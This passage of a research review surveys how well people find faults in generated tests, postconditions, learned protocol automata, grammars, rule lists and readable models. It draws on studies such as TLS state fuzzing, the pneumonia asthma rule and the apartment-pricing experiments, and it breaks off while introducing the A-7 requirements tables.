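A checker compares statements with the code, so it cannot help if the code itself is wrong. Suppose a function should add up the first n elements of a list, but its loop stops one element early. For the first four elements of [4, 5, 6, 7, 8], it returns 15 instead of 22. Some tools generate tests by running the code and recording what it returns, so they would produce a test that expects 15. That test would pass, and a person would have to notice that 15 is wrong.

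In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, Honfi and Micskei (2017) gave this task to 54 graduate students in Budapest. Each student judged 15 generated tests for one of two open-source projects, a Bitcoin library or a mathematics library. The researchers had inserted three faults into each project. Students could run the tests, step through the code and read the comments that described what each method should do. They spent about two minutes on each test.

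The median student misjudged 33% of the tests that recorded a fault and 25% of the correct ones. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. On average, students caught 77% of the faulty tests in the Bitcoin library and 60% in the mathematics library, where the faults were in classes other than the one under test. More work experience did not significantly improve the detection of faults. Students with one to two years in industry wrongly rejected 27% of the correct tests, compared with 16% for those with less than six months.

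Students made several mistakes about behavior that the written description did not cover. One fault was in a check for impossible inputs. The comments did not mention this check, although it follows from the mathematical definition. In another case, the code correctly returned infinity for a very large number, but many students rejected the test, probably because they expected an error message. The researchers later repeated the study with two more projects. In *Classifying generated white-box tests*, Honfi and Micskei (2019) report a median misclassification rate of 20% across all 106 students.

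These studies all included both correct and incorrect statements, so their results can be put on one scale. The ranges below cover the different programs within a study. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

| Study | What people judged | What they could use | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | assertions | code and description | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
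| Staats and colleagues, undergraduates | invariants | code on paper | 41–60% | 26–32% | 0.4–0.8 |
| Staats and colleagues, graduates | invariants | code on paper | 46–74% | 9–29% | 0.5–1.5 |
| Honfi and Micskei, first 54 students | single tests | code, comments, test runs and debugger | 60–77% | 20–23% | 1.0–1.6 |

The students who judged tests did best, probably because they could run the code and because each test covered only one input and one output, whereas an assertion or invariant covers every input. People who judged whether a single trace satisfies a temporal-logic formula also did better than people who had to search for a bad one. But the faults, the participants and the time available all differed between these studies, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed.

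### Postconditions that are too weak

The wrong assertions and invariants in these experiments were all too strict for the code they described. Reviewers of safety specifications need above all to notice the opposite error, and on that the evidence is much thinner. Consider the correct postcondition for `common`:

`assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))`

The postcondition requires the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only elements that are in both lists. A function that always returned an empty list would meet these requirements. The postcondition is still correct by the experiment's definition, and 92% of participants accepted it.

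Better models than the ones in the experiment still make this kind of error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a trial on 110 programs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions that were too weak. One allowed results below −1 that the correct version excludes. The verifier accepted it, because code that meets a strict condition also meets a looser one. Assertions about particular test cases revealed that the postcondition was too weak.

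Kaufman and Murali compared participants' completeness ratings for the correct postconditions with a computed measure of how many deliberately introduced bugs each postcondition would catch. They interpret the correlation between the two as a sign that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness. But the correlation was only 0.18, which leaves about 97% of the variation in the rankings unexplained. Programmers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a postcondition is complete.

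## Do people find faults by inspecting learned automata and grammars?

When an assertion is too weak, nothing on the page shows the missing condition. An automaton can make some faults easier to see. If it describes the system faithfully, unwanted behaviour appears in the diagram as an arrow that a reader can follow. Security researchers have found serious flaws in widely used software by reading such diagrams.

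### How a program learns an automaton

Most of this work builds on L\*, an algorithm by the computer scientist Dana Angluin. It treats the system as a black box, which means that it can send inputs and record the responses but can't look inside. It works as follows:

1. Send short sequences of inputs and record the responses. These are called membership queries, because in the original version each one asks whether the system accepts a sequence.
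2. Group together the sequences after which the system has so far responded in the same way. Each group becomes a state in a provisional automaton, the hypothesis.
3. Search for a counterexample, a sequence to which the system and the hypothesis respond differently.
4. If there is one, use it to split a state and return to step 1. If the search finds none, stop and return the hypothesis.

Suppose the warehouse's loading bay has a gate with a badge reader and a button. The button should open the gate only after someone has presented a badge. From short sequences, the program learns that a badge produces a beep, that the button alone does nothing, and that the button opens the gate after a badge. Its first hypothesis has two states:

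| State | Badge | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | beep, go to Ready | nothing, stay in Locked |
| Ready | beep, stay in Ready | gate opens, go to Locked |

This is the gate that the owners wanted. But when the program tries three pushes in a row, the real gate opens on the third. One push must therefore change something inside the gate, and the program adds a state:

| State | Badge | Button |
|---|---|---|
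| Locked | beep, go to Ready | nothing, go to Pushed |
| Pushed | beep, go to Ready | nothing, go to Ready |
| Ready | beep, stay in Ready | gate opens, go to Locked |

A reader can now find the fault by tracing a route from Locked to Ready that uses no badge. If the program had stopped after sequences of two inputs, it would have returned the first table, and even a perfect reader would have approved a faulty gate. This problem arises in practice because no program can try every sequence. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) learned an automaton for software in printers and copiers. Their main difficulty was that a standard tool built good hypotheses but could not find counterexamples to some of the wrong ones.

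*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) also applied L\* to a black box, in this case a recurrent neural network that accepts or rejects sequences. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the sequence. To look for counterexamples, the program divides the network's internal states into a finite number of regions, which gives it a second, rougher automaton to compare with the hypothesis. The comparison showed that some networks that had classified every test example correctly got other simple strings wrong. The program found these strings itself, so the result doesn't show whether a person reading the automaton would have noticed the problem.

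### Flaws that researchers saw in protocol diagrams

The best evidence that people find faults by inspection comes from TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. A client and a server first agree on keys in an exchange of messages called a handshake. Each then sends a message called ChangeCipherSpec to announce that it will start encrypting, and they exchange data only after a final check. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) learned automata from nine implementations. The automata for servers had 6 to 16 states, and most took less than an hour to learn.

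De Ruiter and Poll, both security researchers, read the diagrams themselves. They first checked whether more routes than expected led to a successful exchange of data. Then they looked for unnecessary states, surprising arrows and odd error messages. They found new flaws in three of the nine implementations:

- In Java's implementation, a second route to the exchange of data left out the client's ChangeCipherSpec. The server then accepted unencrypted data, which anyone on the line could read or alter.
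- The diagram for GnuTLS had 12 states, several of which formed a shadow copy of the handshake. A heartbeat message, which normally just keeps a connection alive, led into it. The source code revealed that this message erased the record both sides use to check that nobody has tampered with the handshake.
- In OpenSSL, only one route led to the exchange of data. But after an extra ChangeCipherSpec, the server answered every message with an error that usually indicates wrong keys. It had started to use the same keys in both directions.

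No single rule would have found all three flaws. Counting routes reveals the Java flaw but not the one in OpenSSL. Counting states misses the Java flaw, because the faulty and repaired versions both had nine states. De Ruiter and Poll write that strange extra behaviour is "easy to spot visually" and that the hardest part is deciding whether an attacker could exploit it. They also had to go beyond the diagrams and examine the code or run more tests to find out what had gone wrong.

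*Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) notes that similar uses of learned automata have repeatedly uncovered vulnerabilities in open-source TLS software. Researchers have also inspected diagrams of OpenVPN and the Wi-Fi handshake by eye. Earlier studies of bank cards, online-banking devices and electronic passports found no new vulnerabilities, although one confirmed a known attack on a banking device and showed that a newer version had fixed the flaw. The best-known study of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, is weaker evidence that people find faults by reading automata, because a computer checked the learned automata against temporal-logic formulas.

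These successes don't show what share of the flaws people find, since nobody knew how many there were. The diagrams also showed only behaviour that the researchers had thought to provoke. *A messy state of the union* (2015), from another team working on TLS at the same time, reported unexpected transitions that had stayed hidden for years. The two teams found partly different flaws. De Ruiter and Poll explain this partly by the messages each team could send, since they included heartbeats and the other team included additional kinds of certificate. They also point out that their method would miss a backdoor that opens only after someone sends a particular message 100 times, so the backdoor would not appear in the diagram.

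### What the readers missed

A team led by Paul Fiterău-Broştean learned automata from ten versions of servers for DTLS, a relative of TLS for connections in which messages can get lost or arrive out of order. Reading the automata by hand, they found 22 bugs, four of them vulnerabilities. *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) later checked the same automata by computer, which makes it possible to estimate how much careful readers overlook.

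The researchers wrote a small automaton as a pattern for each kind of bug, such as a handshake that succeeds although the client has sent ChangeCipherSpec more than once. A program searched each learned automaton for sequences that fit one of these patterns and tried them on the real server. It found all 22 known bugs and seven more, so the readers had caught 22 of 29, or 76%. This is an upper limit, because the program could miss any bug for which nobody had written a pattern.

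Of the seven bugs the readers missed, five were of kinds they had not reported in any server, and two were of kinds they had reported in other servers. They caught 22 of the 24 bugs (92%) of the kinds they reported at least once. In this case, the experts seem to have been good at recognising problems they already had in mind, but they may not have been checking the rules that most of the missed bugs broke. A list of requirements might have helped them more than a clearer diagram.

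One of the two bugs of a familiar kind shows why people can miss even a known problem. Java's server completed an invalid handshake only if a client sent a particular sequence of eight messages, and the first six were not enough. To find the bug, a reader would have had to follow that one route through the diagram and remember which messages had already occurred.

Inspection gets harder as automata grow. The automata the team later learned from DTLS clients had between 12 and 387 states. The largest came from OpenSSL, and Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues write that finding its bugs without automation would have been very difficult. Across all the clients, the program found two vulnerabilities and 64 other bugs.

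Testing each suspected bug on the real software also helps guard against automata that don't match the software. In the team's new work on SSH, learning had finished for only one of three servers after two days, so the other two automata were provisional.

### Planted faults in hand-drawn diagrams

Nobody appears to have planted errors in a learned automaton or grammar and measured how many of them readers caught. The closest experiments used diagrams that people had drawn. Ali, Yue and Briand (2012), in *Does aspect-oriented modeling help improve the readability of UML state machines?*, planted faults in diagrams of a lift controller and a videoconferencing system. Graduate students in Pakistan and China, all trained in the notation, compared the diagrams with English descriptions.

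The students saw one of three kinds of diagram. A flat diagram shows every state and arrow at the same level, while a nested one groups states that share behaviour. In the third kind, special behaviour such as an emergency stop has its own small diagram, with a rule for where to insert it in the main diagram. The table gives the average share of planted faults that students found.

| Experiment | System | Flat | Nested | Separate |
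|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 25 students | lift | 19% | 25% | 81% |
| China, 47 students | lift | 28% | 50% | 28% |
| China, 39 students | videoconferencing | 25% | 15% | 36% |

Ali and colleagues conclude that separate diagrams help people find faults. That was clearly true in Pakistan, but in China nested diagrams did better for the lift. Each format's advantage changed so much that it would be unwise to choose a notation for oversight on this evidence.

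The figures for flat diagrams are low partly because of how faults are counted. If the designer forgets the emergency stop, a flat diagram may be missing ten arrows, and each counts as a fault. A reviewer who notices one missing arrow might well find the rest later. Students reading flat or nested diagrams found at least one fault in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the experiment. In the other cases, they in effect approved a diagram that contradicted the text in front of them.

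The flat and nested diagrams had between 5 and 17 states, about as many as the TLS servers, so small size alone doesn't make faults easy to see. The TLS researchers had much more expertise than the students and no time limit, while the students in China had 15 minutes per diagram to find the faults. The planted faults were also of a different kind. They were missing or incorrect arrows and states, and none was simply an extra route like the one that revealed the Java flaw. A missing arrow is harder to notice than an extra route because readers can't find it by tracing the diagram and have to remember that it should be there.

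### Regular expressions and grammars

A regular expression can describe the same set of sequences as an automaton. In *Exploring Regular Expression Comprehension* (2017), Chapman, Wang and Stolee tested how well people read them. They recruited 180 people online who had passed a short test, most of them with programming experience. Each participant saw ten expressions and, for each one, decided which of five strings it matched. Average accuracy per expression ranged from 54% to 95%, while guessing would give 50%.

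Some expressions were much harder than others with the same meaning. Participants were right 94% of the time about `(:|;)`, which matches a colon or a semicolon, but only 66% of the time when numeric codes replaced the two characters. They also did better with `deedo|deedodo` (90%) than with the shorter `deedo(do)?` (77%), in which the question mark makes the last two letters optional. The researchers compared 41 pairs, so one or two differences this large could be due to chance. But participants repeatedly had trouble with numeric codes, and a program that writes summaries can easily avoid using them.

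Expressions whose equivalent automata had more states were, if anything, easier to understand. Chapman and colleagues suggest that these expressions may allow fewer strings, which would make it easier to think of one that matches. The largest automaton had only eight states, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. Participants also had an easier job than a reviewer, since someone else had chosen the strings and participants didn't have to decide whether the expression was what anyone wanted.

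In practice, developers often have to choose the strings themselves. *Regexes are Hard* (Michael, Donohue and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 279 professional developers and interviewed 17. Of those asked, 70% disagreed that regular expressions are more readable than other code. Developers' confidence in an expression often depended on having plenty of sample data, and many found it hard to think of unusual cases. One tested with all the data he could get from a live system but acknowledged that it could not cover every case. Some checked less carefully when colleagues rather than customers would use the results, and one said "I just kind of eyeball it".

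Some developers also skipped checks on expressions they had copied from a source they trusted, although others were more suspicious of copied ones. These reports describe habits and don't measure errors, but a reviewer who trusts the program that extracted a summary might also be tempted to skip checking it.

Grammars can describe nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, that regular expressions can't. Osbert Bastani, one of the researchers behind VIPER, also helped to develop GLADE, an influential program for learning grammars. As Bastani, Sharma and colleagues (2016) explain in *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, GLADE starts from a few valid inputs to a program, such as a PDF reader. It generalises from them and asks the program whether it accepts new inputs. Researchers judge the resulting grammar by two proportions:

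- Precision is the share of inputs generated by the grammar that the program accepts. It is low if the grammar is too loose.
- Recall is the share of valid inputs that the grammar allows. It is low if the grammar is too strict.

A score called F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The original GLADE paper reported scores of 0.90 and higher. For comparison, a grammar that allows half of the valid inputs and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. For *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022) rebuilt the algorithm from its published description, which took about six person-months, and obtained much lower scores. They concluded that the original scores were too optimistic and that some of them measured success on the wrong language. For several real formats, the grammars were megabytes in size and did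 little more than list inputs.

Zeller had worked on a competing approach, so he had a stake in the result. But a group at Berkeley also found GLADE much weaker than its own program, ARVADA, whose F1 averaged about three times as high. By 2026, Bettscheider and Zeller, in *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?*, still saw room for improvement in the field as a whole.

Readers had little chance to notice the problem earlier. *Inferring Input Grammars from Dynamic Control Flow* (2019) points out that the publications on GLADE and three similar tools contain no examples of the grammars the tools produce. These tools pass their grammars to a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs, which can use a grammar even if it is a huge list. Bendrissou and colleagues call such grammars acceptable for fuzzing but bad when the grammar itself is the goal. The episode therefore provides little evidence about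 how well people read grammars, but it does show that an overseer can't assume a learned grammar with a high published score will be accurate, or short enough to read.

Some errors are obvious when a grammar is short and describes something familiar. AUTOGRAM, the earlier tool that Zeller helped to create, learned a nine-line grammar for web addresses by tracking how a Java program processed three examples. One line, `PORT ::= '80'`, allows only the port number that appeared in the examples. Readers who know that web addresses can contain other port numbers will see the error, but others have no reason to question the rule.

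### Why protocols are a favourable case

Protocol researchers usually have a written standard to compare a diagram against, but it is of limited help. Poll, de Ruiter and Schubert observe in *Protocol state machines and session languages* that standards often specify the permitted order of messages poorly. The TLS standard did not include an automaton, and all nine implementations behaved differently. De Ruiter and Poll therefore had to rely on their own knowledge of what a secure handshake should look like.

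They also had a simple rule that most reviewers lack, which is that every unnecessary state or arrow in a security protocol is undesirable. A reader can therefore object to one without knowing what harm it might do. But a warehouse robot may have many acceptable routes to the dock, so an extra one is no reason for suspicion. The reader would have to work out whether each route is safe, which is much closer to the task that people found difficult in the robot game.

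Protocols are also easy to turn into small automata because they use a limited set of messages, and researchers can ignore most of the contents of each message. For a robot that sees through a camera, someone would first have to decide which images count as the same input. If that person treats a stationary forklift and a moving one as the same, the automaton can't distinguish a safe run from a collision. Even for protocols, *State Machine Issues in Network Stacks* (Levillain, 2025) warns that learned automata can be huge and hard to read, and calls for automatic tools to check them.

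Experience with other software is mixed. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing the High-Level Structure of Legacy Code via Software Model Checking*, extracted an automaton from the control code of a domestic heat pump and discovered some unexpected behaviour. Their tool used feedback from its user to decide which details to leave out. Said, Quante and Koschke (2018), in *Towards Interactive Mining of Understandable State Machine Models from Embedded Software*, found that existing methods produced automata too complex for people to understand when applied to real C programs. They too proposed involving the user in the extraction. Such guidance can make a diagram readable, but the user may remove evidence of a fault by leaving out a detail that seems unimportant.

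## Do readable rule lists and decision trees help people notice a model's mistakes?

*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers generally consider decision trees and if-then rules the easiest learned models to understand. In one well-known case, people read a learned rule about asthma and realised that it could endanger patients. Experimental results are more mixed, partly because most experiments test whether people understand a model, not whether they notice that it is wrong.

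### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one of the programs, which learned if-then rules from patient records, produced a rule to this effect:

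`HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)`

Under this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, which was true in the records. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home because earlier ones had survived in intensive care.

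The people training the models were the first to question the rule. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule", Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. His team raised it at the next project meeting, and the doctors, after some thought, explained that it was probably a real pattern caused by the way hospitals treat such patients. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes a similar case, in which researchers found a causal problem while interpreting decision trees and a physician confirmed it.

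The asthma rule was easy to notice because it had a single condition, made sense without the other rules, and contradicted what most people believe about asthma. Most importantly, the error was written in the rule itself, whereas reviewers of a specification that is too loose have to notice that something is missing.

The discovery also led the team to reject its most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could read them. On one set of records, the networks gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they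 could see the weight responsible and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up 56 terms, which readers can each inspect as a graph or a coloured map, and it was slightly more accurate than the unreadable methods it was compared with. It showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed two patterns that the original project had not recognised, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, died less often because they were treated earlier and more aggressively. If the models of the 1990s also contained these two patterns, their readers caught one of at least three dangerous patterns.

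Large models are also harder to check. The same paper describes a model with more than 4,000 terms that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers looked at three patients and the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk, rather than the whole model. They acknowledge that experts can't examine every term carefully in a model of that size, and suggest sorting the terms by importance. The choice of measure affects safety, because a term that endangers a few patients may hardly affect overall accuracy. It would rank higher on a list sorted by the largest effect on any one patient.

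### Understanding a rule and objecting to it

Suppose the warehouse robot's rule list has lost the rule about the warning lamp:

1. If the robot is at the dock, stop.
2. Otherwise, move one cell forward.

An experimenter could ask about this list in three ways.

| Task | Question | Right answer | Must the reader know what the owners want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | The robot is at the edge of the bay and the lamp is on. What does it do next? | It moves forward. | no |
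| Answering questions about the rules | Does the lamp ever affect what the robot does? | No. | no |
| Finding faults | Is anything wrong with this list? | Yes, the robot should wait when the lamp is on. | yes |

A reader can answer the questions about prediction and about the lamp in seconds and still approve the list. Papers often cite good results on any of these tasks as evidence that a model is "interpretable" or "comprehensible". Even the word "validate" can mislead. Piltaver and colleagues use it for a survey task in which people check whether a tree classifies those who smoke more than 15 cigarettes a day as likely to get cancer. Someone could answer correctly even if the tree made no medical sense.

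### Which formats are easiest to read

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect readers. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a practice test and did not take unusually long over a question. Participants read sets of rules about aliens, such as which medicines suit an alien with certain symptoms. They predicted what the rules would recommend, checked whether a suggested recommendation agreed with the rules, or worked out whether changing one symptom would change the recommendation.

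New concepts slowed people down most. When a rule set defines a term and then uses it in other rules, the reader has to remember the definition or look it up. Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra rule added about one. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference. People were faster when the researchers wrote a concept out in full inside a rule than when they named it and defined it separately. A program that writes summaries might therefore do better to avoid inventing terms, although names could become useful once a reader knows them well.

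None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may explain why the difficulty slowed them down. Questions about changing one symptom took longer and were harder than simple predictions.

Lage and colleagues chose aliens so that participants' knowledge of medicine or food wouldn't affect the results. This isolates how well people read the rules, but it removes the kind of knowledge that let people object to the asthma rule, because participants couldn't tell that a medicine was wrong for an alien. Lage and colleagues say that connecting such tasks to finding errors remains future work.

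They chose unordered sets of rules partly because of a 2016 experiment in which readers understood them better than ordered lists. In an ordered list, a short rule such as the robot's "otherwise, move one cell forward" has a long meaning, because the reader has to add the opposite of every earlier condition. In an unordered set, each rule contains all its own conditions. (Two of them can then apply to the same case and disagree, so the set needs some way to settle conflicts.)

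The experiment involved 47 students on a data-mining course at Stanford, who saw rules for diagnosing diseases in one of the two formats.

| Task | Unordered set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions of the patients who get a given diagnosis | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct answers to true-or-false questions | 97% | 82% |

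People who read the ordered list often forgot the conditions that earlier rules had excluded. But the gap can't be attributed to the format alone, because different programs had learned the two sets of rules, and readers of the ordered list had to check more than eight conditions per rule on average, compared with about three for the unordered rules. The designers of the unordered method also ran the experiment. Still, the difference in the students' descriptions is very large, and their mistakes fit the explanation that they forgot the excluded conditions.

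The experiment could also have tested whether students noticed a fault in the ordered list, which left out two rare blood cancers and so could never diagnose them. But students were never asked whether the list had a gap, and they could have scored full marks without noticing it.

Studies of tables and trees differ on which format is best. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared tables, trees and two kinds of rules. People were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables, and preferred them. But *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites one study in which trees worked better than tables and another in which structured text worked better than both. The task may explain part of the difference, since people in the study where text did best had to find the conditions that lead to a given result.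 In the first robot-game experiment, decision trees were no better than formulas or English.

Improving the layout may be safer than switching between a table and a tree. In its own experiment, *Visualizing Rule Sets* found that people read rules much faster, and no less accurately, when each feature had its own column, so that all the conditions on age, for example, lined up. Columns could also make a missing condition visible as an empty cell, but the experiment didn't test this.

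According to Piltaver and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues also found that participants were less accurate and less confident with larger models, and that answering logical questions about a model was considerably harder than using it to classify a case. An organisation that tests its reviewers only on classifying cases will therefore overestimate how well they understand the model as a whole.

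Another problem with asking people to rate comprehensibility is that, according to Piltaver and colleagues, they find a model less comprehensible when it conflicts with what they know about the subject. The asthma rule was useful because it conflicted with what people knew. A program that searched for the summaries with the highest ratings might leave out such rules, and reviewers would lose their best chance to notice a problem.

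### Bugs in rules for the home

Home-automation apps let people without programming experience write rules such as "if the sun sets, turn on the porch light". In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) identified ten kinds of bug in these rules, involving timing, the order of steps and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which had a bug, and asked them to predict what would happen. For most kinds of bug, people made worse predictions when the bug was present.

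Readers who mistakenly expect a bad rule to produce good behaviour have no reason to object to it, and even those who correctly predict the bad behaviour may not object. People's accuracy in predicting what sound rules do also overstates how well they understand faulty rules, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to understand.

Readers can misunderstand a rule's timing, for example. Suppose the robot's rule is "if the lamp turns on, wait". If the lamp is already on when the robot arrives, the rule does not trigger, and the robot drives into the bay. A reader who takes "turns on" to mean "is on" will expect the robot to wait. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, report that non-programmers often confuse momentary events with lasting conditions. Many of the engineers and computer scientists who judged the phrase "once R becomes satisfied"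 made a related mistake, so experience with software may not prevent it.

Other faults arise only when two rules interact. If the same event triggers one rule that locks a door and another that unlocks it, each rule looks harmless on its own, but the owner may believe the door is locked when it is unlocked. In an exploratory survey, 447 people tried to identify undesirable patterns like this one, and their success varied considerably between scenarios. They also did not always consider the patterns that security tools flag to be undesirable. This makes fault-finding harder to score, because a person who accepts a flagged rule may have missed the problem or may not mind it. In *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello (2019) had 15 people try a program that highlights possible conflicts and simulates the rules step by step. It helped them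 identify problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

### Overpriced apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best controlled evidence on whether people correct a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a formula that added, among other things, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but everyone saw the same facts, and the predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments.

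In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, some of them without a model. Those with a model followed these steps for each of 12 apartments:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See its prediction.
3. Give their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version. Both groups would have done better if they had accepted the model's prices unchanged.

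The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, found the same result. The test statistics in the paper imply modest differences, roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Still, advocates of readable models would hope for the opposite effect, and the people who best predicted the model's prices were among those who corrected it least.

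Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. People might also have stayed close to their own guess of the model's price. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't, so those guesses can't be the only cause. But when people saw a red warning about the unusual combination of rooms, both groups corrected the model more, and the gap between them essentially disappeared.

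Participants in these experiments used a model on one case after another, whereas a reviewer in an oversight scheme must decide whether to approve the model itself. The formula was also a sum, and the researchers caution that results might differ with decision trees, rule lists or expert users. So the experiments don't show that a reviewer would be better off without a readable summary.

The researchers' own work suggests that a readable formula can help people find a model's mistakes. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that this would have been much harder with a model they could not read. The formula seems to have distracted people who were estimating prices, but it helped the researchers find a way to make the model fail. A reviewer could do the same by using the formula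 to work out which apartments would get absurd prices.

### Data scientists and suspicious charts

Professionals do not necessarily read models this way. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues, including Caruana, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had a readable model of the same family as the newer pneumonia model, and the other five had an unreadable model and SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each fact about a person contributed to a prediction. The researchers built six common problems into the task.

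| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not suit the present. | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model. | 8 of 11 |
| Someone had filled in missing ages with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns recorded the same information about education. | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands. | 3 of 11 |
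| Three names for federal employment counted as three categories. | 1 of 11 |

The questions about the old data and the 20 wrong predictions were fairly directly about those problems. For the other four problems, the researchers asked only how a fact such as age related to income, and the 11 data scientists noticed the problem in 11 of 44 cases, or 25%. The conditions were generous, since each question pointed to the right part of the model and any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a success. The percentage is rough because there were so few participants, and the study couldn't measure a false alarm rate because it had no matching set of charts without problems.

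Like the asthma rule, the jump at age 38 was visible and implausible, since nothing about turning 38 should make a person rich. But one participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The modellers in the 1990s saw a strange pattern as a reason to ask the doctors, whereas this participant took the chart as evidence that the pattern was real. Another participant ran a statistical test on the same data, got the same answer and felt reassured. But the error was in the data, so the test could only confirm that the pattern was there.

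Participants were also confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important facts appear the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they read the charts to some extent. But they did not mention suspicions significantly more often than the others, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready. An oversight scheme that records only approvals would miss such doubts.

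In a later experiment on such tools, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a similar model, with the false ages and the duplicate education column still in the data. People who had ready-made charts took about a fifth as long as those who had to write their own code to examine the model, and gave answers that were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more mental effort. The researchers attribute the result to satisficing, which is also Siu and colleagues' explanation for why people approved faulty specifications in the robot game. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because people without charts also had to work more closely with the data, which may be what helped them.

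*How do I fool you?* (2019) found in a study with domain experts that a readable summary can also lead people to trust an untrustworthy model. In the 2024 experiment, accurate answers tended to come from people who were more sceptical, less confident and less satisfied with the tools. This result was exploratory and may not be causal, but it gives an organisation a reason to measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch with each format before adopting the one they find most comfortable.

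## What errors remain after professionals have reviewed a formal specification?

Most participants in these experiments were students or volunteers who had about an hour. Engineers who approve requirements for an aircraft know the machine, can take far longer and have more to lose from a mistake. In several cases, someone found more errors in a formal document after such experts had finished reviewing it.

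### Tables for an attack aircraft

The A-7 was an attack aircraft of the US Navy. Its flight program had more than 16,000 lines of code, and its requirements were in tables that researchers had designed for engineers to read. Before a revised version came out in 1992, two teams carefully reviewed it. One consisted of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, and the other of the engineers who maintained the program. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, then ran a program over the tables to test two properties:

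- Coverage means that a table gives a result for every possible case.
- Disjointness means that a table never gives two different results for the same case.

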